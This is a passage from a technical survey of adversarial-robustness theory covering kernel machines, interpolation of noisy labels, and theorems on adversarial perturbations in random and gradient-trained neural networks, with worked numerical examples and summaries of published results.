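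where $g$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at distance 0 and vanishes beyond distance 1. On a high-dimensional unit sphere, random training points are almost certainly more than 1 apart, so the bumps do not interfere with one another at the training points. The function fits every label, however noisy, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$.

A kernel machine that keeps only $m$ centres has about $md$ parameters, so its lower bound grows like $\sqrt{n/m}$. With one centre for every hundred training points, the bound is ten times as high as with a centre at every point. A full kernel machine's parameter count does not prevent it from being smooth, and its smoothness depends on the kernel, the length scale and how closely it fits the noise.

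## Theorems about kernel machines: smoothness, noise and interpolation

The RKHS norm limits a kernel machine's steepness more directly than the number of parameters does. The norm after training depends largely on how closely the model fits noisy labels, so most theorems about the robustness of kernel machines concern noise and interpolation.

### How far the norm limits a change in the score

In the function space that a kernel defines, the value of $f$ at $x$ equals the inner product of $f$ with the function $K(\cdot,x)$. This fact is the reproducing property. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

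$$|f(x)-f(x')| = |\langle f,\;K(\cdot,x)-K(\cdot,x')\rangle| \le \|f\|\,\|K(\cdot,x)-K(\cdot,x')\|.$$

The squared length of the difference is $K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x')$. For a normalised kernel, meaning one with $K(x,x)=1$, this gives the bound introduced earlier, $\|f\|\sqrt{2-2K(x,x')}$. For the Gaussian kernel, the inequality $1-e^{-u}\le u$ simplifies it to

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \frac{\|f\|\,\|x-x'\|}{\ell}.$$

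If the norm is 10 and the length scale is 5, moving the input by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 changes the score by at most 1. An input with a margin of 1 therefore keeps its predicted label under any perturbation shorter than 0.5. On a 784-pixel image, a max-norm limit of 8/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 0.88, which raises the bound to 1.76.

With the same numbers, the Laplacian kernel gives a bound of 4.4. Its bound grows with the square root of the distance when the distance is small, so halving the perturbation does not halve the bound. The same function has different norms under the two kernels, so these bounds don't show that Laplacian machines are less robust.

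A perturbation shorter than $\ell m/\|f\|$ cannot change a Gaussian kernel machine's predicted class at an input with margin $m$. This distance is tiny if the margin is small or the norm is large, and ordinary training can produce a large norm. Suppose two training points with opposite labels lie a tenth of a length scale apart. The smallest norm that fits both labels exactly is $\sqrt{2/(1-K)}$, or about 20, where $K$ is the kernel value between the two points. The bound therefore guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within about a twentieth of a length scale of each point. This is almost exact, because the class boundary runs midway between the points. If the points are ten times closer together, the norm is about 200 and the guaranteed distance is ten times shorter.

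The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because the norm adds up contributions from the whole training set. For example, if 10,000 training points are all at least seven length scales apart, the function that interpolates their ±1 labels has a norm of about 100. The bound then guarantees the correct sign only within a hundredth of a length scale of each point. But near a training point the function is practically a single bump, and a full length scale away its score still has the correct sign and a magnitude of 0.61. So although a small norm can prove that a kernel machine is robust, one with a large norm may be robust too.

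### Regularisation as protection in feature space

The function $\phi(x)=K(\cdot,x)$ maps an input $x$ to a point in feature space. The score $\langle f,\phi(x)\rangle$ is linear in $\phi(x)$, even if it is nonlinear in $x$. The exact formula for linear models therefore applies, and an attacker who can move $\phi(x)$ by up to $\rho$ in any direction can lower the margin by exactly $\rho\|f\|$.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, used this kind of argument to interpret an SVM's norm penalty as protection against perturbations. For each training point,

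$$\max\big(0,\,1-yf(x)+\rho\|f\|\big)\;\le\;\max\big(0,\,1-yf(x)\big)+\rho\|f\|.$$

The left-hand side is the worst hinge loss the attacker can cause. The right-hand side is the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm, so an SVM that keeps the right-hand side small also keeps the worst-case loss small. If the attacker instead has a single budget $\rho$ to share among all the training points, and some training point has a margin no greater than 1, the attacker can do no better than use the whole budget on that point. The worst-case total loss is then exactly the ordinary total loss plus $\rho\|f\|$.

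Yadav and colleagues object that this work contains no experiments and covers only perturbations in feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, however, the guarantee also covers attacks on the input. Moving the input by a distance $t$ moves $\phi(x)$ by at most $t/\ell$, so protection against perturbations up to $\rho$ in feature space includes every input perturbation up to $\rho\ell$. This bound grows with the length scale, so $\rho=0.1$ covers input changes up to 0.5 when $\ell=5$, but only up to 0.05 when $\ell=0.5$. The worst perturbation in feature space is parallel to $f$, and usually no input corresponds to the point it leads to. A model that guards against it therefore gives up some accuracy to resist an attack that usually can't be carried out.

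Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, turned the idea into a training method for regression. They minimise the average of

$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}\big(y-\langle f,\phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\big)^2,$$

which extends the formula for adversarially trained linear regression to kernels. Adversarial training on perturbed inputs would require a separate search at every training point, with no guarantee of finding the worst perturbation. In feature space the worst case has a formula, the objective is convex, and a series of kernel ridge regressions with changing weights on the training points solves it.

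Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this loss is at least as large as the loss from any input perturbation that moves $\phi(x)$ by no more than $\delta$. For $\delta=0.1$, this covers perturbations of up to about 0.1 length scales with the Gaussian kernel, but only 0.005 with the Laplacian. (Their own table gives larger values for these kernels, because it has $\delta$ where their definition of distance implies $\delta^2$.)

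They also show that setting $\delta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ works well on clean data without knowledge of the noise level, which kernel ridge regression would need to choose its penalty. But the protected distance then shrinks as the training set grows, so a defender who faces a fixed perturbation budget has to keep $\delta$ fixed and accept some loss of accuracy.

### The best achievable adversarial risk in regression

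These bounds take the function $f$ as given. Hou and colleagues ask how robust a function any method can learn from noisy data. The training labels are $Y_i=f^*(X_i)+\xi_i$, where $f^*$ is the true function and $\xi_i$ is noise. The inputs cover the cube $[0,1]^d$ without gaps or heavy concentrations, and $d$ stays fixed as the number of examples $n$ grows. An estimate $\hat f$ has the adversarial risk

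$$R_A(\hat f,f^*)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\big|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2.$$

The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$, and the estimate at the moved input must still match the true value at the original input. Even the true function has positive risk under this definition. For $f^*(x)=x$ in one dimension, the risk is about $r^2$.

The best possible rate depends on the smoothness $s$ of the true function, which is roughly the number of derivatives whose average square is finite. Hou and colleagues assume a limit on the size of these derivatives and consider the hardest function that satisfies it. The smallest risk that any method can guarantee is then, up to constants,

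$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The $n$ term is the usual error of learning from $n$ noisy examples, which remains when $r=0$. The $r$ term is the error added by the attack. If the estimate's highest and lowest values within the attacker's reach differ by $g$, the attacker can always cause an error of at least $g/2$, because the true value at the original input is a single number. An estimate that follows a sloping function must vary by an amount proportional to $r$, and an estimate that doesn't follow it has a large error even without an attack. If the function is rough, with $s$ below 1, it can vary by as much as $r^s$.

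With $d=1$, $s=1$ and 1,000 examples, the learning term is 0.01. If we ignore constants, the attack becomes the main source of error only when $r$ exceeds 0.1.

### Why early stopping reaches this rate

Hou and colleagues prove that a very wide network reaches the best rate with ordinary training on clean data, provided that training stops in time and $s>d/2$. In the NTK limit, training for a time $t$ gives

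$$\hat f_t(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^\top\mathbf{K}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-t\mathbf{K}/n}\big)Y,$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ have the same meaning as in the Gaussian process formulas, with the NTK as the kernel, and $Y$ is the vector of labels. Along an eigenvector of $\mathbf{K}$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, the network has fitted a share $1-e^{-t\mu/n}$ of the labels by time $t$. Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Rapid wiggles, which it needs mainly to reproduce the noise, come last. Stopping at time $t$ therefore acts like a ridge penalty of about $1/t$.

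The proof splits the adversarial risk into the ordinary error and the variation of $\hat f$ within the attacker's reach:

$$R_A\le 2\,\mathbb{E}|\hat f(X)-f^*(X)|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}|\hat f(x')-\hat f(X)|^2.$$

Earlier work showed that training until $t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$ gives the best ordinary error. At that time the estimate's norm of smoothness $s$ is still bounded, which limits the variation to the order of $r^{2\min(1,s)}$. The stopping time does not depend on the attacker's budget $r$, so the person training the network need not know it.

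This result is about a fairly ordinary kernel, despite its connection to networks. The NTK of a network with rectified units defines the same function space as the Laplacian kernel, with an equivalent norm. The functions in this space have smoothness $(d+1)/2$. Hou and colleagues use the Laplacian kernel in place of the NTK in some of their proofs.

### What happens when a model fits noisy labels exactly

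If training continues for long enough, the network interpolates the labels, noise included. About $nr^d$ training points lie within the attacker's reach, up to a constant. At each of them the interpolant equals the true value plus noise, so the attacker can simply move to the point with the worst noise. With normally distributed noise, the largest of 100 values is typically 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 10,000 is 3.9. The square of the largest value grows like the logarithm of the number of points. This is the core of the proof by Hou and colleagues that, as $nr^d$ grows without limit, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times

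$$\log(nr^d).$$

The interpolant's risk grows slowly but without bound as the amount of data increases. A model that always predicts zero has bounded risk because the true function is bounded, so with enough data the interpolant does worse than that model.

Hou and colleagues also prove that the network is this vulnerable before it fits the labels perfectly, once the training time exceeds $n^{6/d+1}$. With one-dimensional inputs and 1,000 examples, this threshold is $10^{21}$, while the optimal stopping time for $s=1$ is about 100. The theorems don't cover training times between these two values.

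The argument uses nothing about the kernel except that the function passes through the labels. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove the corresponding result for every method that interpolates, whatever its architecture. They also allow a tolerance $\delta$, the largest permitted gap between a prediction and its training label, and find that the damage depends on it:

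- If $\delta$ is at least a sufficiently large constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, fitting the labels to within $\delta$ does no harm to the best achievable rate. The largest of $n$ noise values is of this size, so the model can ignore the noise.
- If $\delta$ stays bounded while $n$ grows, the risk cannot shrink to zero once $nr^d$ is of order 1, and it grows like $\log(nr^d)$ when $nr^d$ is larger than a multiple of $\log n$.
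- If $\delta$ stays bounded and $nr^d$ is small, the best achievable risk gains an extra term of about $nr^d$, which is roughly the chance that the attacker can reach any training point at all. With two inputs, this term is $n$ times as large as the unavoidable $r^2$.

More data can therefore make interpolating models less robust, because more training points with noisy labels then lie within range of an adversarial perturbation. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size".

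Interpolating with a kernel like the NTK in a fixed dimension can leave a large error even on clean inputs, so the theorem about the NTK interpolant does not show that an accurate model can be easy to attack. Hou and colleagues therefore also analyse a kernel from earlier work by Haas and colleagues, with which overfitting is harmless on clean inputs. This kernel is the NTK plus a small Laplacian kernel with the extremely short length scale $n^{-3/d}$. The NTK part learns the smooth function, and the Laplacian part adds a narrow spike at each training point to fit its noise.

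With two input variables and 1,000 examples, the spikes are about a thousand times narrower than the typical gap between neighbouring training points, and together they cover around a millionth of the square. A random test input almost never lands on one, so the ordinary error goes to zero as $n$ grows. But an attacker looks for the spikes, so the adversarial risk grows at least like $\log(nr^d)$. Hou and colleagues call this risk infinite in their introduction, but they prove only this logarithmic lower bound.

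### Risk during training in experiments

Hou and colleagues computed the NTK predictions at successive training times on three datasets: a noisy sine curve with one input, a similar function with five inputs, and medical records used to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements. They used attack radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. In every case the adversarial risk fell early in training and rose later. The rise was drastic with one input, while on the other two datasets the risk levelled off. They also trained a real network with 100,000 hidden units on ten points. Its risk followed the same pattern, and the final function had sharp peaks at the noisy labels.

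Hou and colleagues take the late rise as confirmation of their lower bound, but this is convincing only for one-dimensional inputs. With 400 training points spread over a five-dimensional cube, fewer than one test input in a thousand has a training point within 0.05. An attacker can therefore rarely reach a training point with a noisy label, so the rise must have another cause, such as the general roughness of an overfitted function.

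They also tried to repair the overfitted model by averaging its predictions over randomly perturbed inputs after discarding extreme values. This kept the risk stable with one input but performed poorly on the other two datasets.

The simulations by Peng and Yang distinguish interpolation from poor accuracy more clearly. The table gives median squared errors for learning the curve $x^3-x$ from 80 noisy examples.

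| Method | No attack | Attack radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial fit, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same fit, altered at the training points to come within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same fit, altered to come within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local fit with infinite weight at each training point, which interpolates | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest training label | 0.534 | 0.959 |
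| Smallest-norm interpolating network with one hidden layer | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods are equally accurate without an attack, so their errors under attack differ only because some fit the labels more closely than others. More data reduced the error under attack for methods that do not interpolate but increased it for methods that do. On another curve, with an attack radius of 0.1, going from 80 to 300 examples lowered the local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised that of the interpolating local fit from 1.233 to 2.246.

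Peng and Yang found a similar pattern in an ordinary network with three hidden layers that predicted cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its error on clean inputs rose by 14%, while its error at an attack radius of 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The best epoch to stop training was 20 under attack and 30 without an attack. The relative damage was smaller when the network used all seven predictors.

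### Data with very many inputs

When there are about as many input variables as training examples, or more, training points lie far apart and an attacker can rarely reach one. Interpolation can still do harm by making the weights large.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear regression on inputs that vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. The smallest-norm interpolant uses the weak directions to fit the label noise. Suppose there are a million weak directions, each with variance one millionth, and 1,000 training labels with noise of variance 1. Fitting the noise requires weights with a squared norm of about 1,000. On clean test inputs, these weights add only 0.001 to the squared error, because the inputs hardly vary in the weak directions. But an attacker can move the input in any direction,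 and a perturbation of length 0.1 can add at least $0.1^2\times 1{,}000 = 10$.

This is similar to Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, but for regression instead of classification. Hao and Zhang prove that as $n$ grows, the ordinary error can go to zero while the adversarial risk goes to infinity, even though the true function is robust. A ridge penalty does not fully solve the problem because, under further conditions, any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the ordinary error shrink more slowly than the interpolant's. Hao and Zhang extend the main result to wide networks with one hidden layer in the NTK limit, although Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions effectively turn the NTK into a linear model.

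Hao and Zhang attribute the interpolant's lack of robustness to noise, and remark that without noise it is always robust. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, appear to contradict them. They also study linear regression, but with noiseless labels and isotropic Gaussian inputs, which vary equally in all directions. In their setting, $d$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio, and the attacker may only move inputs in directions that leave the true value unchanged. Part of the interpolant's weight vector points along the true one, and the rest lies in directions that the attacker can exploit. Ridge regression shrinks the exploitable part faster than it damages the useful part.

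The benefit of a ridge penalty varies in size. With twice as many inputs as examples and a perturbation budget of 0.4, the formula gives a risk of 0.77 for the interpolant and 0.75 for ridge regression with the best penalty. With eight times as many inputs as examples, the interpolant's risk is 1.09, which is worse than the risk of 1 from always predicting zero.

The two papers define harm differently. Without noise, the interpolant is a projection of the true weights, so its norm is never larger than theirs. Hao and Zhang's point is that its adversarial risk therefore cannot grow without bound, but a regularised model can still have a lower adversarial risk.

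Donhauser and colleagues found the same benefit from regularisation for adversarially trained logistic regression. In one experiment, flipping some of the training labels lowered the unregularised model's robust error because the model could no longer fit all the perturbed training points, but the best ridge penalty still did better. Interpolation is not always harmful in classification, however. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible adversarial risk if the perturbations are moderate.

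Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, vary the size of the model instead. They study a random-features model, which is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values while training adjusts the output weights. With enough hidden units, it approximates a kernel machine. They derive an exact formula for its risk after adversarial training when the true function is linear, the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, and the numbers of hidden units, examples and input dimensions grow in proportion.

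Without an attacker, the error is lowest with infinitely many hidden units, but when there is an attacker, adding units eventually increases the error in many settings. For example, with three examples per input, no noise and an attack budget of up to 0.5, the error is lowest when there are somewhat more hidden units than examples, and rises as more units are added.

With a budget of 1 or more, the adversarially trained model did worse than always predicting zero at every size examined. A perturbation of that length can shift the true value by a full standard deviation, which makes the result less surprising. It is also compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, under which only models that fit noisy labels closely need many parameters to stay smooth. Hassani and Javanmard see no clear reason why a robust model should interpolate.

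### How much carries over to image classification

| Work | Task | Number of inputs | Distribution of inputs | Does the harm require label noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Regression | Fixed | Spread over a cube | Yes |
| Peng and Yang | Regression | Fixed | Spread over a cube | Yes |
| Hao and Zhang | Regression | Larger than the number of examples | A few strong directions, many weak ones | Yes |
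| Donhauser and colleagues | Regression and linear classification | In proportion to the number of examples | Isotropic Gaussian | No |
| Hassani and Javanmard | Regression with adversarial training | In proportion to the number of examples | Isotropic Gaussian | No |

The theorems with a fixed number of inputs are restricted to regression, but this is not the most serious obstacle to applying them, because classifiers that fit wrong labels are also vulnerable. Suppose that 1% of training labels are wrong and a classifier fits them all. If the attacker can reach 100 training points whose true class is the same as the input's, the chance that at least one has a wrong label is 63%. The logarithmic growth disappears for classifiers because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

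The geometry is a greater obstacle. If 60,000 training images were spread evenly across the cube of all possible 784-pixel images, the closest one to a new image would typically be more than 10 away in Euclidean distance. A perturbation limited to 8/255 per pixel can move an image at most 0.88. Real images cluster, so their neighbours are closer, but clustering violates the assumption that the data cover the cube.

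The positive result about early stopping has a similar limitation. With 784 inputs, the condition $s>d/2$ requires the true function to have more than 392 derivatives. For a function with $s=1$, the term $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ is still 0.97 after 60,000 examples, so the theory gives almost no indication of how well a model could learn.

Hao and Zhang's mechanism looks more relevant, because images also vary little in most directions. But a linear model with 784 weights cannot in general interpolate 60,000 noisy labels. A kernel machine can, since its feature space may have infinitely many dimensions, but Hao and Zhang's linear theorem would then apply to perturbations of the features instead of the pixels. The work of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor has the same limitation. Hao and Zhang's NTK theorem covers perturbations of the input itself, but it requires more input dimensions than training examples.

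So none of these theorems settles whether a kernel machine that interpolates image labels is easy to fool. Yadav and colleagues attacked such machines and suggest that one that nearly interpolates may still be robust on test images.

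## Theorems about neural networks with random and with trained weights

A neural network has random weights before training, which makes it much easier to analyse than a trained one. Researchers have worked out how far a typical input to such a network is from the decision boundary, and the result also holds for many Gaussian processes. Proofs about trained networks need stronger assumptions, but a few show that gradient descent can produce an easily fooled network even though a robust one of the same kind exists.

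An untrained network has not learned to classify inputs correctly, so in the theorems about random weights an attack counts as successful if it flips the sign of the score.

### The distance to the boundary in a random network

A linear score $w\cdot x$ with random weights shows what to expect from a random network. If the $d$ weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, the absolute value of the score is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is about the same, because $w$ has a length of about 1.

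A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The square root of that is about 388, so the distance to the boundary is about 1/388, or 0.26%, of the input's length. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the photograph has length 388, and a change of length about 1 is enough to flip the sign.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved that deep networks with random weights keep at least this distance, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers networks with fully connected layers, convolutional layers, pooling and connections that skip layers, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. In that limit the score is a draw from a Gaussian process, so they first prove the result for Gaussian processes whose kernels meet two conditions:

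$$\sqrt{K(x,x)}\ge C\|x\|,\qquad \sqrt{K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x')}\le MC\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The probability that the boundary passes within a distance $r$ of $x$ is then at most $\delta$ if $r$ is no larger than about $\delta\|x\|/(M\sqrt d)$, ignoring logarithms. The score at $x$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{K(x,x)}$, and the condition on the right limits how much the score typically changes within a distance $r$. The boundary can be that close only if the score at $x$ is smaller in magnitude than this change, and the probability of that is proportional to $r$.

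$M$ is 1 for a network without pooling. Pooling merges neighbouring pixels and weakens the guarantee. For example, shrinking a grid of 224 by 224 positions to 7 by 7 raises $M$ to 32.

The Gaussian kernel has $K(x,x)=1$ everywhere, so it violates the condition on the left for very long inputs. But the proof needs that condition only at the input under attack, and for a length scale $\ell$ the same argument gives a distance of about $\ell/\sqrt d$. The Laplacian kernel is too sharply peaked to meet the condition on the right. In both cases the guarantee applies to a random draw from the prior. De Palma and colleagues extend it to Bayesian training only if the true labels come from the same random network.

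The figure of 0.26% is a scale, not a guaranteed distance. With the theorem's constants, the boundary of a network without pooling has a 90% chance of being further away than 0.00012% of the photograph's length, about 2,000 times less. De Palma and colleagues note that their constants are not sharp. When they attacked random networks, the distances closely followed the predicted scaling for networks with about 100 or more inputs.

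They also prove that moving an input in a direction fixed in advance is far less dangerous than moving it in the worst direction. When the input moves in a fixed direction, the output of a network without pooling has a 90% chance of keeping its sign for a distance of at least 6% of the input's length, regardless of the number of inputs.

The effect of training on these distances depended on the data. De Palma and colleagues trained residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, to separate odd from even MNIST digits and to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. On real digits, the trained networks had about the same distances as random ones, but on CIFAR-10, training cut the distance to roughly a third. A change of only 0.02% of the image's length was enough to fool the standard CIFAR-10 network of Fawzi and colleagues, while the scale for a random network with 3,072 inputs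 is 1.8%. Random weights are therefore a poor guide to how close a trained network's boundary can be.

### Attacks that provably work on random networks

The guarantee gives a lower bound on the distance. Theorems about attacks give an upper bound and explain why gradient methods find the perturbation so easily.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first such theorem in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input $x$ and most choices of weights, moving the input by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) flips the sign of the network's output after a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the result holds even if the layers don't become narrower.

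*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) largely confirmed this for networks with one hidden layer and showed that one gradient step is enough. For rectified units, the hidden layer must be somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide. In the experiments, a gradient step flipped the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples once the network had more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but had to be larger before every attack succeeded.

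*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width, so exponentially wide random networks are vulnerable too. The 2022 theorem also applies to the Gaussian processes that infinitely wide networks become, so the lower and upper bounds for these processes nearly match.

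### Why one step is enough

Bubeck and colleagues consider inputs of length $\sqrt d$. At such an input, a random network with one hidden layer has a score of size about 1 and a gradient of length about 1. If the gradient were constant, a step of length about 1 against it would bring the score to zero. The rest of the proof shows that the gradient hardly changes over this distance.

For a rectified unit, the gradient changes only when the unit switches on or off. The unit's input $w\cdot x$ has a typical size of 1, and moving $x$ by a distance of 1 in a fixed direction changes it by about $1/\sqrt d$, so the unit switches only if its input was already close to zero. With $d = 150{,}528$ inputs, about 0.08% of the hidden units switch. Their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the gradient changes by about 4% of its length.

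This calculation holds for a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights, but an attacker knows them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change at every point of a fine grid of possible perturbations, and then between the grid points. Wider networks need a finer grid, so the theorem limits the width. Montanari and Wu avoid the grid by proving that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses.

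In a network with several layers, a unit that switches in an early layer affects every layer after it. Bartlett and colleagues split the change in the gradient into one term per layer and bound each term separately. The narrowest layer before a given point in the network limits how many independent directions a perturbation can have there, and therefore how fine the grid must be.

Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. The theorems do confirm it for random weights, but near-linearity alone does not bring the boundary close. A ReLU network without offsets satisfies $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$ exactly. If the network is nearly linear around $x$, the distance to the boundary is therefore about

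$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the gradient. In a random network the gradient has a random direction, so it is almost perpendicular to the input and $|\cos\theta|$ is about $1/\sqrt d$. Training can change this angle. A network whose gradient points more nearly along the input can be just as linear and much harder to fool.

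### Very deep networks

The attack theorems for ReLU networks assume a fixed number of layers, and Bartlett and colleagues prove that some limit on depth is necessary. In a random ReLU network with at least $d^3$ layers of suitable width, the score is almost the same for all inputs of a given length. With probability at least 90%, the sign of the score never changes, so the network has no adversarial examples.

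The reason is that each layer of rectified units reduces the angle between any two inputs. If the angle before a wide layer is $\theta$, the angle $\theta'$ after it satisfies

$$\cos\theta'=\frac{\sin\theta}{\pi}+\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\Big)\cos\theta.$$

Two inputs that point in opposite directions are 90 degrees apart after one layer, 71 degrees after two, and about 5 degrees after 100. With enough layers, the network's outputs for the two become indistinguishable. Such a network resists attack only because it assigns every input to the same class, so this extreme depth is not a defence. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, the theorem requires more than $10^{15}$ layers.

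With some other kinds of unit, depth does not remove adversarial examples. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves a theorem that holds at any depth for networks of units whose output changes sign when their input does, such as the hyperbolic tangent. Such a network gives $x$ and $-x$ opposite scores, so it can't assign every input to the same class.

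### Convolutional networks

Daniely's proof uses the isoperimetric inequality, but applies it to random weights instead of random data. If rotation does not change the distribution of the first-layer weights, feeding a fixed input to a random network is equivalent to feeding a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. The fixed network's output takes each sign on a substantial share of the rotated inputs, so by the isoperimetric inequality most rotated inputs are close to one where the output has the opposite sign. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about how images are distributed, unlike those of Fawzi and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues. It shows that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks but does not provide an attack.

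Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that an attack of one gradient step flips the sign of the network's output with a probability of at least 95%. The step's length is about the input's norm divided by the square root of the total number of input coordinates. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions rather than ReLUs, and layers that do not widen much from one to the next.

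Neither paper's results apply well to ordinary photographs. In a convolutional network, each position in the image holds several numbers, called channels, and a colour photograph has three (red, green and blue). Daniely's guarantee for an arbitrary input weakens as the number of channels falls, regardless of the number of pixels, and with three channels it is almost vacuous. Daniely and Mehalel require the number of channels to exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. For 224 by 224 positions that logarithm is 10.8, so three channels are enough only if the constant, which they leave unspecified, is small.

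### How training can select a network that is easy to fool

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They train both layers by gradient flow on the logistic loss or the similar exponential loss. Both losses keep falling as the scores grow, so the weights go on growing even after the network has classified every training example correctly. Earlier work by other researchers established which direction the weights approach. It satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution of

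$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example},$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and offsets. Training has no explicit penalty on $\|\theta\|$, so this preference for small weights is an implicit bias of the algorithm.

For a linear model without an offset, the solution of this problem is also the most robust one on the training data. With a hidden layer, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the training examples. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with $d$ training examples, half from each class. Each example has a single non-zero coordinate of size $\sqrt d$. The table below uses $d=784$, so every example has length 28. It adds a third network and the weight norms to their comparison. All three networks give every training example a score of exactly 1 or −1 with the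 correct sign.

| Network | Hidden units | Squared norm of all weights | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with a threshold | 784 | 1,572 | 14 |
| One unit per example, without a threshold | 784 | 56 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, without a threshold | 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

(Doubling the weights into a rectified unit and halving the weight out of it does not change the network's output. The norms in the table are for the scaling that makes them smallest.)

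With thresholds, each unit responds only near its own example, and an attacker must move the input a distance of 14 before any other unit switches on. Without thresholds, all the other units are exactly at their switching point, so a small move towards the opposite class switches on all 392 of that class's units at once. Their small contributions together outweigh the one unit that supports the right answer. Removing the thresholds greatly reduces the weight needed, and sharing one unit among all the examples of a class reduces it even more, so the implicit bias favours the designs that are easiest to fool.

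The theorem makes this precise for more general data. The training inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each class has a fixed share of the $m$ examples. The theorem requires $m\le (d+1)/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different examples. If the examples are exactly perpendicular, $m$ can be about $d/3$. Every network that satisfies the first-order conditions then has an adversarial perturbation of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$ at every training example. However, a ReLU network with one hidden unit per example can classify all the examples correctly and withstand every perturbation of length up to a fixed fraction of $\sqrt d$.

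Under the first-order conditions, each hidden unit's incoming weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples. The coefficients have the same signs as the examples' labels if the unit raises the score, and the opposite signs if it lowers the score. Moving an input against $\sum_i y_i x_i$ therefore reduces the input to every unit that raises the score and increases the input to every unit that lowers it. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for negative examples, makes the network misclassify every training example. Because it depends only on the training data, it also transfers to any other network of this kind that gradient flow could reach from the same data.

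In experiments on random points with random labels, Vardi and colleagues found that this perturbation also worked on training sets far larger than the theorem allows, up to $d^{1.5}$ examples for $d$ between 100 and 1,000. It changed the predictions on at least 92% of the training points, and its length stayed well below $\sqrt d$. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. Because the labels were random, the networks could only memorise them, so these experiments don't show what happens when a network generalises.

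### Clustered data and new inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to test inputs. Their data form $k$ Gaussian clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, and each coordinate of an input varies around the cluster centre with standard deviation $\sigma\le 1$. The training set can be arbitrarily large, and slightly more than $k$ examples are enough for high clean accuracy.

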